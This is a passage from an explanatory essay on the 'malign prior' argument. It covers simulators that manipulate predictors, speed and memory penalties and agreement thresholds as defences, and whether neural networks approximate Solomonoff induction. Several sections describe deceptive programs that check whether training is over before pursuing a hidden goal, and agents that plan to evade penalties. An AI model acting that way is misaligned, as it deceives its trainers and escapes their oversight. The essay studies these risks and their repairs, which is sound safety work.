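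| Milkmaid, simulated | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 |

For the Holy One, the simulation hypothesis needs 100 extra bits to describe the simulators' universe, but the pointer to her is 250 bits shorter because the simulators have singled her out. The odds are therefore 2^150 to 1 that she is in a simulation. The milkmaid's simulation hypothesis needs the same 100 extra bits, but her pointer is no shorter, since the simulators have no reason to choose her. For her, the odds are 2^100 to 1 against a simulation. The two women could share all their knowledge of Bayaria and still disagree, like Matolcsi's farmer and Oracle.

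The milkmaid and the Holy One would agree if the evidence were in the laws. Kosoy imagines that metacosmology could explain the precise value of a physical constant, because simulators happen to like simulating worlds with that value, and that nothing else could. The simulation hypothesis would then save bits on the laws, and the milkmaid would save as many as the Holy One. Kosoy thinks it would be rational to take the simulators seriously in that case. A simulation hypothesis that explains facts everyone can check has ordinary evidence in its favour, but the case for one that explains only why the predictor receives this particular stream of data depends on the cartesian point of view.

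One commenter doubted that a sensible reasoner would ever take the simulation seriously. He was confident that no metacosmological argument could persuade him to stab his family, and he couldn't imagine being more than 95 percent sure of one. Kosoy replied that people already accept harm that looks strange when it is for someone's good, as in surgery, and that some have done terrible things because they believed in heaven and hell. She thought he had doubts because nobody yet knows any metacosmology. His caution is reasonable for people who have only informal arguments, but it may not protect a predictor that can do the calculations.

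### A predictor that doesn't expect to be in a machine

Wyeth used to think that the malign prior argument didn't describe an attack. He believed that the Solomonoff prior is a sound way to reason, so its probabilities should reflect reality. If it assigned a substantial probability to being in a simulation, then people should too. In April 2025 he explained why he had partly changed his mind, and he gave most of the credit to Sam Eisenstat, a researcher he had talked to.

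Wyeth was persuaded because Solomonoff induction has no bias towards hypotheses in which a predictor is processing the data. But anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it. A predictor that ignores this will be surprised that its data arrive in a robot or a brain, and Wyeth thinks this inappropriate surprise could lead it to radical conclusions.

Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify that the data reach a machine that makes predictions. A hypothesis about Adversaria doesn't need those bits, because Adversaria's inhabitants imitate only such data, but it needs 90 bits to specify Adversaria itself. If everything else is equal, Adversaria is 10 bits ahead, which favors it by about 1,000 to 1. A predictor that assumed it was running on a machine wouldn't count the 100 bits against the intended hypothesis, and Adversaria would be 90 bits behind.

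Wyeth compares the malign prior argument with intelligent design. Someone who regards the mind as separate from the physical world might ask why they are a conscious being and not a rock, and answer that a conscious creator made the universe and takes a personal interest in them. They had then better find out what He wants, in case He overturns the natural order. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists". Wyeth had assumed that Occam's razor would rule out both God and Adversaria, since each adds something to the description of the world. He now accepts that such an argument carries more weight under Solomonoff induction than people might give it, because being a thinking thing counts there as a coincidence that needs explaining.

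Wyeth adds that the surprise is justified in one way, since Solomonoff induction can't run in our universe. He doesn't know whether the argument applies to the approximations that a robot could use. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to prove that the failures people commonly attribute to AIXI when it is part of its own world really occur, mainly for a variant that treats its own actions and observations as one sequence drawn from the universal prior.

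Removing the surprise wouldn't stop Matolcsi's Oracle from suspecting a simulation, because it already knows that it is an Oracle and thinks that most Oracles are simulated. Wyeth has identified an error in Solomonoff induction, but a predictor without that error could still reach the same conclusion by comparing the numbers of simulated and real Oracles.

### How far ahead the simulators could be

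Dai's comparison of a real planet with a simulated one suggests that counting could enormously favour the simulators, if each of Adversaria's trillion simulations has about as much weight as the real Predictoria. Dai adds that civilisations like Adversaria must together have nearly as much weight as civilisations like Predictoria, so a civilisation that reaches Predictoria's stage must be fairly likely to build such simulations later. He thinks the number of simulations would more than make up for the civilisations that never build them. If only one in a thousand did, that would subtract 10 bits from the simulators' advantage, while a trillion simulations would add 40 bits.

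Wyeth doesn't accept the 40 bits. He told a commenter that running a trillion simulations certainly doesn't give a civilisation a trillion times as much weight as running one. As with the restarted simulations, all the pointers have to share a fixed total weight.

Wyeth also argues that Adversaria can't save many more bits than it takes to specify. The saving comes from the targeting advantage. But Adversaria is full of intelligent life, so a program could use Adversaria's laws to define intelligence and then look for it in the real Predictoria. If Adversaria takes 90 bits, the intended hypothesis shouldn't need much more than 90 bits to specify that its planet has intelligent life. The extra bits are for the code that recognises intelligence in Adversaria and finds it in Predictoria. Cohen and Christiano couldn't agree on the length of similar search code.

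Wyeth then lists what the argument requires of the two worlds:

- Adversaria has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there instead of being written into the program.
- This has to happen fairly early, so that a short pointer can reach the simulations.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
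- They need plenty of computing power, and they may have to coordinate with other simulators.
- Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, because otherwise Adversaria must run far more simulations to include it.
- Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria, presumably only roughly.

If six of the demands on Adversaria were independent, and each ruled out nine in ten candidate worlds, picking out a world that met those six would take about 20 bits. That is little compared with a pointer of several hundred bits, but it could easily cancel the narrow lead that Wyeth's reasoning allows. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and he isn't sure whether the question has any practical importance. Matolcsi also doubts that his own argument matters in the real world for now, because a truthful Oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for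 more ordinary reasons.

### Whether an agent can refuse

Several commenters under Wyeth's post discussed whether an agent could protect itself by refusing to cooperate. One argued that the malign prior is mainly a problem of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs. Simulators imitate an agent's data only because they expect to influence the agent. If the agent would never do what they want, they have no reason to simulate it, so it can conclude that they aren't.

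He based this on *logical decision theory*, under which an agent chooses as if its choice also determined every accurate prediction of that choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor called Omega puts a fortune in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. An agent that is sure to leave the second box alone can be confident that the fortune is in the closed box.

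He also sketched a formal version. Let O be the agent's observations, q the real world, and s a world where simulators reproduce O to gain influence. The simulators are malign if P(s | O) is greater than P(q | O). Let R be the fact that the agent ignores the simulators when making decisions. Simulators who knew R would have no reason to act, so P(s | O, R) = 0 and the real world is more probable.

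Another commenter replied that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory. To reason about Omega, an agent must already believe that Omega exists and know how it behaves. Those beliefs come from a prior, which may be malign. To the agent, malign hypotheses look like ordinary beliefs about the world, so it may have no idea that there is anything to refuse. Even the suspicion that its beliefs are meant to manipulate it would come from the same prior.

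The first commenter answered with the example of an agent that wonders whether a demon is simulating it and will punish it for disobedience. The critic suggested replacing the demon with a world model that the agent can't inspect and that suddenly predicts disaster from most of the available actions. The agent has to rely on that model to choose any action, and no part of the prediction is labelled as a simulator's threat. The critic said he didn't understand what ignoring the simulators would mean in that situation. The first commenter admitted that he couldn't formalise the idea in a comment.

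The probability is zero only if the simulators also know in advance who will refuse. If they can't tell the one predictor in ten that gives in from the nine that don't, they may imitate the data of all ten. A policy of refusal would then make the simulations less worthwhile but wouldn't eliminate them. Refusal helps most when the agent can recognise the simulators' influence and the simulators can recognise the agent's policy.

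Wyeth suggested that an agent following *causal decision theory* is safe from bad bargains with other worlds. Such an agent considers only the effects of its own actions, so it bargains only within the universe it believes it is in. A commenter pointed out that simulators can change that belief. If the agent learns that 99.9 percent of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, it will obey, because obeying will probably cause a reward.

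Wyeth answered that the agent will learn from experience if the promised rewards don't arrive. He added that threats may stay credible longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the punishment is real. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior traps AIXI in this way without any simulators.

### Whose values and whose prior

Matolcsi's advice to weigh each case by what is at stake seems to avoid the dispute, because it lets people accept that they are probably in a simulation and still act as if they weren't. Christiano expressed a similar view in a reply to Kosoy, writing that malign hypotheses might dominate his predictions about his own experiences but wouldn't dominate the things he considers morally valuable.

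This requires the agent to know what is valuable. In a discussion of Christiano's original post, one commenter objected that an AI that has to learn human values from observation doesn't know this yet. Simulators could show it creatures that behave like humans until it has adopted their values, and then reveal that they want something else. Another participant replied that an AI in the real world could ignore all simulations and learn the right values from real people. He withdrew the reply when he saw that someone would have to define formally which hypotheses count as simulations.

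A commenter on Wyeth's post asked whether the prior itself is mistaken. If the Solomonoff prior gives each world the weight it deserves, the simulators are offering a fair trade, because their world matters more. If it gives too much weight to worlds that are a few bits simpler, the simulators can exploit the error by persuading the prior's users to exchange their universe for a small share of another. He thought any prior that was wrong by a few orders of magnitude would have the same weakness, since some civilisation probably lives in a world it overweights. He later agreed with Wyeth that real AI systems probably wouldn't be vulnerable to this, because they wouldn't be simple Bayesian reasoners with a prior they could never revise.

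His distinction assumes that there are correct weights. But the weights depend on which universal machine is used, and nobody has found a principled way to choose one. Someone who thinks a prior is only a personal judgment can still say that the simulators' world has more weight than they would give it, but not that the weight is a miscalculation.

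## Proposed repairs to the prior and to the way it is used

People can try to make a predictor safer without first agreeing on the correct weights. The malign prior argument needs all seven of its steps, so a repair only has to block one. Most proposals change the prior to give the agents' programs less initial weight, but people can also keep the prior and change when they act on its predictions.

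### Charging for running time

The agents can take as long as they like to evolve and study other worlds, because the Solomonoff prior does not penalize running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, which he defined in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and published in a separate paper in 2002, does penalize it. He postulates that the total probability of all strings that take longer than t steps to compute is inversely proportional to t. In *The New AI*, he argues that if a machine generates our data, it probably has limited computing resources too.

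The definition relies on a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits and gives a program of n bits 2^(i−n) steps. A 10-bit program therefore gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. The speed prior of a string x is

S(x) = the sum, over all phases i, of 2^(−i) × the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that output x in phase i.

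Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that this equals a simpler sum, up to a constant factor. Write t for the number of steps that p takes to output x. Then S(x) is roughly

the sum of 2^(−2 × length of p) / t, over all programs p that output x.

They also propose a variant that drops the 2 in front of the length:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) / t, over the same programs.

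Doubling the running time halves a program's weight under either prior. But an extra bit of length divides the weight by four under Schmidhuber's prior and by two under the variant. Relative to length, running time therefore counts half as much under Schmidhuber's prior as under the variant.

This difference can decide whether the agents win. Suppose three programs have matched all of a camera's data so far. The numbers are invented. Each prior's column gives each program's penalty in bits, so a lower figure means more weight.

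| Program | Length | Steps | Solomonoff | Variant | Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple world whose agents imitate the data | 500 | 2^220 | 500 | 720 | 1,220 |
| Our universe from its beginning | 560 | 2^200 | 560 | 760 | 1,320 |
| A local model of the camera's surroundings | 600 | 2^40 | 600 | 640 | 1,240 |

The agents' world is 100 bits ahead of the local model under the Solomonoff prior. Under the variant, the long simulation falls 80 bits behind. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the agents' world is still 20 bits ahead.

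The penalty is mild because it grows only with the logarithm of the running time. It is just 332 bits even for a program that takes 10^100 steps. In the earlier example of the typist, the program for another universe had 4,000 bits, the one for the Earth 53,000 and the one for the room about ten million. A few hundred bits wouldn't change that order. The speed prior therefore helps only if some fast program without agents is almost as short as the one with agents.

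A harsher penalty could rule out such simulations, but it would also count against the program that computes our own universe, which is slow too. In the table, that program drops to last place under both speed priors. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) raises this problem. Physicists know many ways to approximate a quantum system much faster than by exact simulation, but no one has observed such a shortcut in nature. A predictor with a strong speed prior would expect these shortcuts, and so might wrongly predict that an experiment will fail if its outcome is very hard to compute.

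Hubinger's example of balls bouncing in a box shows how a speed prior can also generalise badly. Suppose that in all the data so far, each ball has collided only with its near neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair of balls for a collision, or 499,500 pairs for 1,000 balls. A faster program checks only neighbours, and it fails once the balls mix. In defence of speed priors, Hubinger replies that more varied data would include some mixing, and that many things people want to predict, such as human brains, evolved under pressure to save energy, which favours fast computation.

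### What speed priors guarantee

A speed prior gives up some of the Solomonoff prior's accuracy, but less than one might expect. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the data and takes N² steps to output the first N bits. A speed prior that divides each program's weight by its running time gives this one a weight of 2^(−100)/N², so the predictor's total log loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ N bits. This bound is about 140 bits after a million observations and 180 after a trillion, compared with 100 bits under the Solomonoff prior for any number of observations.

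For random sources, Filan and colleagues compare the variant with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. They assume that a program can estimate those probabilities, up to a constant factor, in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. If the informed predictor's expected loss is L, the extra loss from using the variant is at most

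2D + 2√(L × D),

where D grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. With L = 10,000 and D = 25, for example, the extra loss is at most 1,050.

They couldn't prove a similar result for Schmidhuber's prior, and they suspect that none holds. The difficulty comes from the prior's doubled penalty for length. A series of 1,000 fair coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than 1,000 bits, so the prior penalizes it by about 2,000 bits. The proof therefore allows about one bit of extra loss per toss, which is too much for a useful guarantee.

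Both priors are computable but impractical. Approximating Schmidhuber's prior takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the data, and the method given for the variant takes doubly exponential time. Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation of any fixed accuracy. If one existed, a fast program could use it to run Putnam's construction and generate a sequence that the prior predicts wrongly at every step. But the prior should make only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence.

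If a polynomial-time program generates the data, predicting with Schmidhuber's prior also takes only polynomial time, while the method for the variant still takes exponential time. But Schmidhuber's prior has the weaker guarantee and penalises the agents less. The loss bounds of both priors, like the Solomonoff prior's, limit only the total loss, so they don't rule out a false answer on a critical prediction.

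### Fast programs that search for other programs

A stronger hope is that the fastest program for a task has no hidden goals. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether this is true of *minimal circuits*, the smallest networks of logic gates that solve a task. A deceptive program has to spend time checking whether it is still in training, and an honest program can skip that step. Christiano explained that the claim is hard to prove because, if the unwanted part is thoroughly mixed up with the useful part, no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one that still works.

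Evan Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that for some tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well is deceptive. He assumes that there is a set of tasks for which this circuit first searches for a way to solve the task it is given, then runs what it finds. "Classify this image, given these labelled examples" might be such a task, since people solve it by training a model. He also assumes that for at least one task in the set, the search finds something deceptive.

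Hubinger then combines the set into one large task, which begins by presenting one of the original tasks. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same searching circuit as before, so on some inputs it runs a deceptive program. The circuit itself may have no hidden goal, but the fastest search looks for a program that is easy to find rather than one that runs fastest. That program is probably short, and according to the malign prior argument, agents are to be expected among short programs. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee", because a penalty on the outer program doesn't carry over to the programs it finds.

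One commenter doubted that the fastest circuit would search. People use machine learning because they can't write the solution directly, but a minimal circuit could already contain the answer that a search would find. If there were only a few tasks, it could identify which one it had received and run a ready-made solution. Hubinger replied that stored solutions take up more space as tasks are added, whereas a learning algorithm stays the same size. For example, a program that finds the lowest point of any smooth bowl-shaped curve would do better to follow the slope downhill than to look up the answer in a table. The commenter conceded that a table would fail on infinitely many inputs but still expected a collection of good direct methods to beat a search.

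Another commenter pointed out that the proof uses nothing specific to deception. It shows that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks has a certain property on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit has that property. The proof therefore can't establish that deceptive circuits of this kind exist. That claim depends on Hubinger's two assumptions, which are plausible for large and varied sets of tasks but unproven.

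### Setting a price for time against length

*Musings on the Speed Prior* explains why a penalty on time can't work alone. If speed is nearly all that matters, the best program is a table that lists every answer in the data, which can't answer any new question. A usable prior therefore has to penalise length too, and someone has to decide how many bits of length should count the same as a doubling of time. Hubinger is sceptical that anyone knows how to set this trade-off, although he thinks that moving towards speed probably increases safety. He finds circuit size attractive because the number of gates measures both computation and description length, so no one has to set the trade-off, but he doesn't know whether it balances the two correctly.

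A post from April 2022, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, is more optimistic. Its author thanks Hubinger for long discussions and disagrees with him. The post compares three programs that perform equally well in training:

- An honest program stores the goal it is supposed to pursue.
- A fast deceptive program stores that goal too, but first checks whether training is over, in which case it pursues another goal.
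- A short deceptive program stores only a very simple goal of its own. Each time it runs, it has to work out that it should cooperate for now, and what its trainers want.

The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, so it scores worse under any mixture of penalties on length and running time. The short deceptive program is a more serious competitor because it saves bits by leaving out the intended goal. Whether it scores better than the honest program depends on whether storing a fact is penalized more than rediscovering it. The author expects storage to carry the smaller penalty, since a search usually has to consider many wrong answers before it finds the right one.

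Suppose the intended goal takes 200 bits to store, and rediscovering it makes a program about 1,000 times slower, or ten doublings of its running time. If each doubling adds one bit, as in the variant of the speed prior, the deceptive program's total penalty is 190 bits smaller than the honest program's. The honest program has the smaller penalty only if each doubling adds more than 20 bits. But at 20 bits per doubling, the program for our universe in the earlier table, which takes 2^200 steps, would receive a penalty of 4,000 bits for time alone.

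For practical use, the author suggests starting with a small limit on computation time and raising it until some program performs well. The honest program should succeed first, because the deceptive ones have to do everything it does and more. This fails if programs can keep memories between runs. As both posts point out, a deceptive program can then work out its plan once, store the conclusion and spend almost no extra time afterwards. Agents in a simulated world could save time in the same way, by making their plans before the first bit of data is due.

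### Charging for memory

A prior can also penalize hypotheses for the memory they use. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses such a penalty in the design of an AI agent that shouldn't seek power. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent tries to maximize only the rewards in the current episode. Nothing it causes outside the room can affect those rewards, so it has no incentive to seek influence there.

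But the agent has to learn this from data, and two models of the world fit the data equally well. In one, its reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other, it is the number stored in a certain part of the computer's memory. The models agree as long as nobody tampers with the memory. However, an agent that believed the second model might try to trick the operator into changing the stored number after leaving the room. Only the prior can separate the two models, as with the intended hypothesis and a malign one that has made no mistakes yet.

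Cohen and colleagues use a prior based on a machine with two work tapes. Between episodes, the machine can use an unlimited tape. During an episode, it can use only a tape of ℓ cells, and the model's prior weight includes a factor of β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that needs to simulate only the room during an episode can pause its simulation of the outside world and update it afterwards on the unlimited tape. A model that also simulates outside events during the episode presumably needs more cells. If β is 1/1,000, each extra cell lowers the weight as much as about 10 extra bits of description length, so 20 extra cells would be equivalent to about 200 bits.

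The safety result depends on the *Space Requirements Assumption*, which is that every sufficiently accurate model that makes rewards depend on the agent's effects outside the room needs more memory during an episode than the true model. Under that assumption, as β approaches 0, the chance that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The proof compares the true model with all the models that need more memory, taken together. If the true model's prior weight is more than 1,000 times their combined weight, the chance that such models keep returning to the lead forever is less than one in 1,000.

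For evidence, they looked at agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of game-like tasks and found that memory use increased with the size of the environment. They regard this as a proof of concept. The result supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it doesn't test the assumption for a model of a room and the world around it.

A severe penalty also counts against the true model. If modelling the room takes a million cells and β is 1/1,000, the true model starts about ten million bits behind one that uses no cells, and the agent needs data to make up the difference. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes.

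The penalty was also not designed for agents inside a simulated world. Such agents could do all their planning on the unlimited tape between episodes, then leave a compact program on the limited tape to produce the answers. The penalty would affect them only if that program needed more cells than a straightforward model of the room.

### Choosing the machine at random

According to the figures in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the agents save 20 to 30 bits by targeting predictors whose universal machine makes the agents' world short to describe. A predictor's owners could try to remove this saving by choosing the machine at random. If only one machine in a million favours a certain world, a randomly chosen machine probably won't favour it.

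But the malign prior argument needs only one suitable world, and the owners can't know how many there are. If there were a million such worlds, each favoured by a different one-millionth of the machines, any machine the owners drew would favour one of them. The random choice would prevent agents from counting on a particular predictor, but the predictor could still contain agents.

Averaging over many machines has a similar weakness. Imagine a universal machine that reads 20 bits, uses them to select one of about a million other universal machines, and runs the rest of its input on that one. Agents whose world has a short description on one of the million machines need 20 extra bits to select it, which roughly cancels the low end of their saving. They keep their other savings, including those from ignoring data that nobody uses.

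Someone also has to choose the set of machines and the chance of drawing each one, and Müller's results suggest that no choice is neutral. If the set consists mostly of awkward machines, the shortest programs may all begin with an interpreter for a more convenient language, as in the example of python^10. The interpreter would add the same number of bits to the malign and intended hypotheses, so the odds between them would be the same as in the convenient language.

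### Removing the pointer

Kosoy traces the problem to cartesian predictors, whose hypotheses must be longer to include a pointer to the predictor's own data. In 2021, she and Alexander Appel published *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of induction that doesn't need this pointer. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions, instead of a single one, for beliefs that leave some questions open, and prepares for the worst case within the set.

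In this theory, a hypothesis describes a physical world and the computations in it, but has no output channel. The agent knows its own program. When it observes something, it asks whether the world runs that program with the observation as input, rather than which place in the world would supply those bits. The same test applies wherever the program runs, so the hypothesis doesn't need extra bits to specify the place.

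This would remove the reward for copying data to a place that is easy to describe. In the earlier example of the Holy One, removing the pointers leaves 200 bits for the hypothesis that she is real and 300 for the simulation. The odds were 2^150 to 1 in favour of the simulation and become 2^100 to 1 against it. Evidence about the world's laws could still favour a simulation hypothesis, as Kosoy thinks it should.

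The theory requires an agent's goals to be about which computations take place, and the agent can never prefer that a computation doesn't take place. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary values, such as wanting to prevent a mind from suffering. The theory is also far from a practical method of prediction.

A smaller change would be to keep the Solomonoff prior but assume from the start that a machine is processing the data. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* identifies the lack of this assumption as the mistake in Solomonoff induction, but doesn't offer a replacement. Neither does the 2025 work on embedded agents. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations, but a program that outputs this combined sequence still needs a pointer to where the sequence occurs in a world.

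### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

A malign hypothesis does harm when someone acts on its false answer, so people could keep the prior but refuse to act whenever serious hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) develops this idea for a program that learns to imitate a person, called the demonstrator, and can ask the demonstrator to take over at any step.

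The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior probability. It uses a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. For each possible action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and takes the action with that probability. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives the demonstrator a 90 percent probability of turning left and 10 percent of turning right, while another gives 60 and 40 percent. The imitator turns left 60 percent of the time, turns right 10 percent of the time, and asks for help the other 30 percent.

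Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help less and less often. They also prove a limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator always in control. Both results hold in any environment and don't require it to reset. The main assumption is that the imitator's list of models includes the true model of the demonstrator.

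In an example of the method, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each client wants certain features, such as a Michelin star, to appear with certain probabilities, and leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match them. The imitator starts with about half a million models and an α of 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

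The same rule could catch the agents' false bit. In the earlier example, where the malign hypothesis has a 20-bit lead, the intended hypothesis has about a millionth of the combined weight when the two first disagree. If α is one in a billion, the predictor considers both hypotheses and asks because they disagree. If α is one in a thousand, it ignores the intended hypothesis and acts on the false answer.

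The designers therefore have to set α low enough without knowing how far behind the intended hypothesis is. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, but they admit that someone would have to estimate that weight. For an intended hypothesis of 1,000 bits, that would mean an α below 2^(−1,000).

Such a low threshold could require more questions than people can answer. At most 1/α models can count as serious at once, because each must have at least a fraction α of their total weight. An α of one in a billion, or about 2^(−30), therefore allows up to a billion models. If each made its first false prediction on a different occasion, people might have to answer a billion questions. With an α of 2^(−40), the number could reach a trillion. As in the restaurant example, far fewer questions may be enough when one answer counts against many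 models, but nobody can rely on malign hypotheses to fail together. In the worst case, the method is practical only if the intended hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the malign ones.

This makes the threshold more useful when combined with another repair. In the earlier table, the local model was 100 bits behind the agents' world under the Solomonoff prior, far outside a 30-bit threshold. Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, it was only 20 bits behind. The speed prior alone would still have followed the agents, but a predictor that also used the threshold would have detected the disagreement and issued a query. A repair to the prior therefore doesn't have to rank the intended hypothesis first if the predictor also uses the threshold.

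Asking also works only if someone can answer. An imitator can hand control to the demonstrator, but if no observation will ever settle a question, the malign hypothesis keeps its weight and the predictor has to decline to answer every time.

The table matches each repair with the step of Christiano's argument that it is meant to block.

| Repair | Step it targets | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
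| Speed prior | 2: agents have unlimited time to evolve and take control | Exact physics loses weight; computing the prior takes exponential time or longer | Even 10^100 steps cost only 332 bits; a fast program may search for malign ones |
| Higher price for time relative to length | 2, and the planning in 5 | Someone has to set the price; too high a price favours lookup tables | Programs can store their plans and avoid repeated charges |
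| Memory penalty | 5, in part: following events in another world | The true model also pays for its memory | Agents may plan while memory is free |
| Random choice of machine | 5: targeting predictors that favour the agents' world | Someone has to choose the set of machines and their chances | The chosen machine may favour some other world with agents |
| Induction without a pointer | 4: using an output channel that is short to describe | Agents can't prefer that a computation doesn't take place | No practical method exists |
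| Agreement threshold | 7: a false answer changes a decision | People have to answer questions or do without a prediction | The intended hypothesis may be more than about 30 bits behind |

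## Whether the argument applies to trained neural networks

Nobody can run the Solomonoff prior, and most predictors that people build are neural networks. A *neural network* is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples, without listing programs or measuring their lengths. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* leaves open whether the argument applies to any approximation that a real machine could use.

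The argument applies to trained neural networks only if they favour simple functions, their kind of simplicity resembles description length, and this preference gives malign hypotheses a lot of weight. Researchers have measured the preference for simple functions and compared it with description length. For the third condition, there are only informal arguments, some theorems and one loosely related experiment.

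### Networks favour simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 one-bit outputs, and there are 2^128 such lists (about 3 × 10^38). They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. How often a function appears is its prior probability, before any training.

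They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting repeated patterns. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity on this measure. The number of functions grows roughly as 2^K, so the two trends cancelled, and simple functions as a group appeared about as often as complex ones. By contrast, a function chosen at random from the whole list would almost certainly be complex.

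To test whether a preference for simple functions helps a network learn, researchers weakened the preference by drawing the starting parameters from a distribution eight times as wide. The altered network still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the huge number of complex ones. The researchers then trained the original and altered networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the test half. When the true function was simple, the altered network made many more test errors than the original. When it was very complex, both networks did badly.

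Mingard and colleagues also compared the results of training with those of a Bayesian calculation that used the random-parameter prior. The two agreed closely, which supports treating a small trained network as an approximate Bayesian predictor. In tests with handwritten digits and small photographs, networks again classified new images less accurately when the starting distribution was wider, but these networks were too large for the full Bayesian calculation. The researchers also think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases that the training method adds.

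### How closely this resembles description length

A string that a short program can produce may still compress poorly. For example, a short program can print the first million binary digits of pi, but Lempel-Ziv compression finds almost no repeated patterns in them. The output of a simulated universe could be similar. The malign prior argument depends on a preference for short programs, even ones that run for a very long time and produce complicated output. A preference for repeated patterns doesn't imply a preference for such programs. Other complexity measures gave similar results, but every computable measure misses some short descriptions.

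The functions in the experiment are also so small that any of them fits in a table of 128 bits. Xu's central estimate for specifying a world with agents was also 128 bits, so a program that simulated such a world would be no shorter than the table. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, said that more work was needed to find out whether the connections to Solomonoff induction were "superficial or profound".

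In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to teach networks Solomonoff induction directly. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained networks to predict up to 256 symbols of output. A large enough network, trained perfectly on unlimited data, would produce the predictions of a Bayes mixture over these programs.

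Larger networks generally had lower log loss, and all of them beat a loose benchmark based on the lengths of the programs, which the networks never saw. Their loss was higher on the output of longer programs. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, including arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers trained directly on those tasks failed on sequences four times as long as those in training.

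Because the random programs were mostly short, these networks could learn a preference for short programs from their data. A language model instead learns mainly from text written by people. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that a language model's ability to learn from examples in its input may be a sign that it roughly approximates Solomonoff induction, but they can't guarantee that even their own networks are as general as that method. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, accept that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this.

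### What a low average loss can hide

Even a network that closely approximates a Bayes mixture on average can fail badly in rare situations. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected total log loss is at most η bits above that of the ideal mixture. Its extra prediction error, averaged over sources according to their prior weights, is at most a constant times η. But for a single source with prior weight w, the extra error can be as large as a constant times η/w. Under the Solomonoff prior, this error can grow exponentially with the length of the source's shortest program.

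The proof uses an opening string that is very improbable under the mixture but certain under one particular source. Suppose the mixture gives this string a probability of one in a billion, and the predictor's next million predictions after the string are replaced with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most 1 bit of loss, and only when the string appears, so the expected loss under the mixture rises by at most 0.001 bits. But when the data come from that particular source, the string always appears, and the next million predictions are useless.

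A single false answer would be even harder to notice. If the predictor gave the correct bit a probability of 2^(−20) after the same string, the expected loss would rise by about 0.00000002 bits. So a low training loss doesn't rule out a false answer at a critical moment. It doesn't make such an answer likely either, because the theorem covers rare errors of every kind, and most of them would serve nobody's goals.

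Li and Teng also show how extra training data can help. If no source is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the expected extra error is at most a constant times log C + Cη. Developers can therefore protect a rare but important kind of task by adding more examples of it to the training data. They first have to know which situations need protection, as with Wentworth's proposal to use practice questions.

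### Goals that a network's prior might favour

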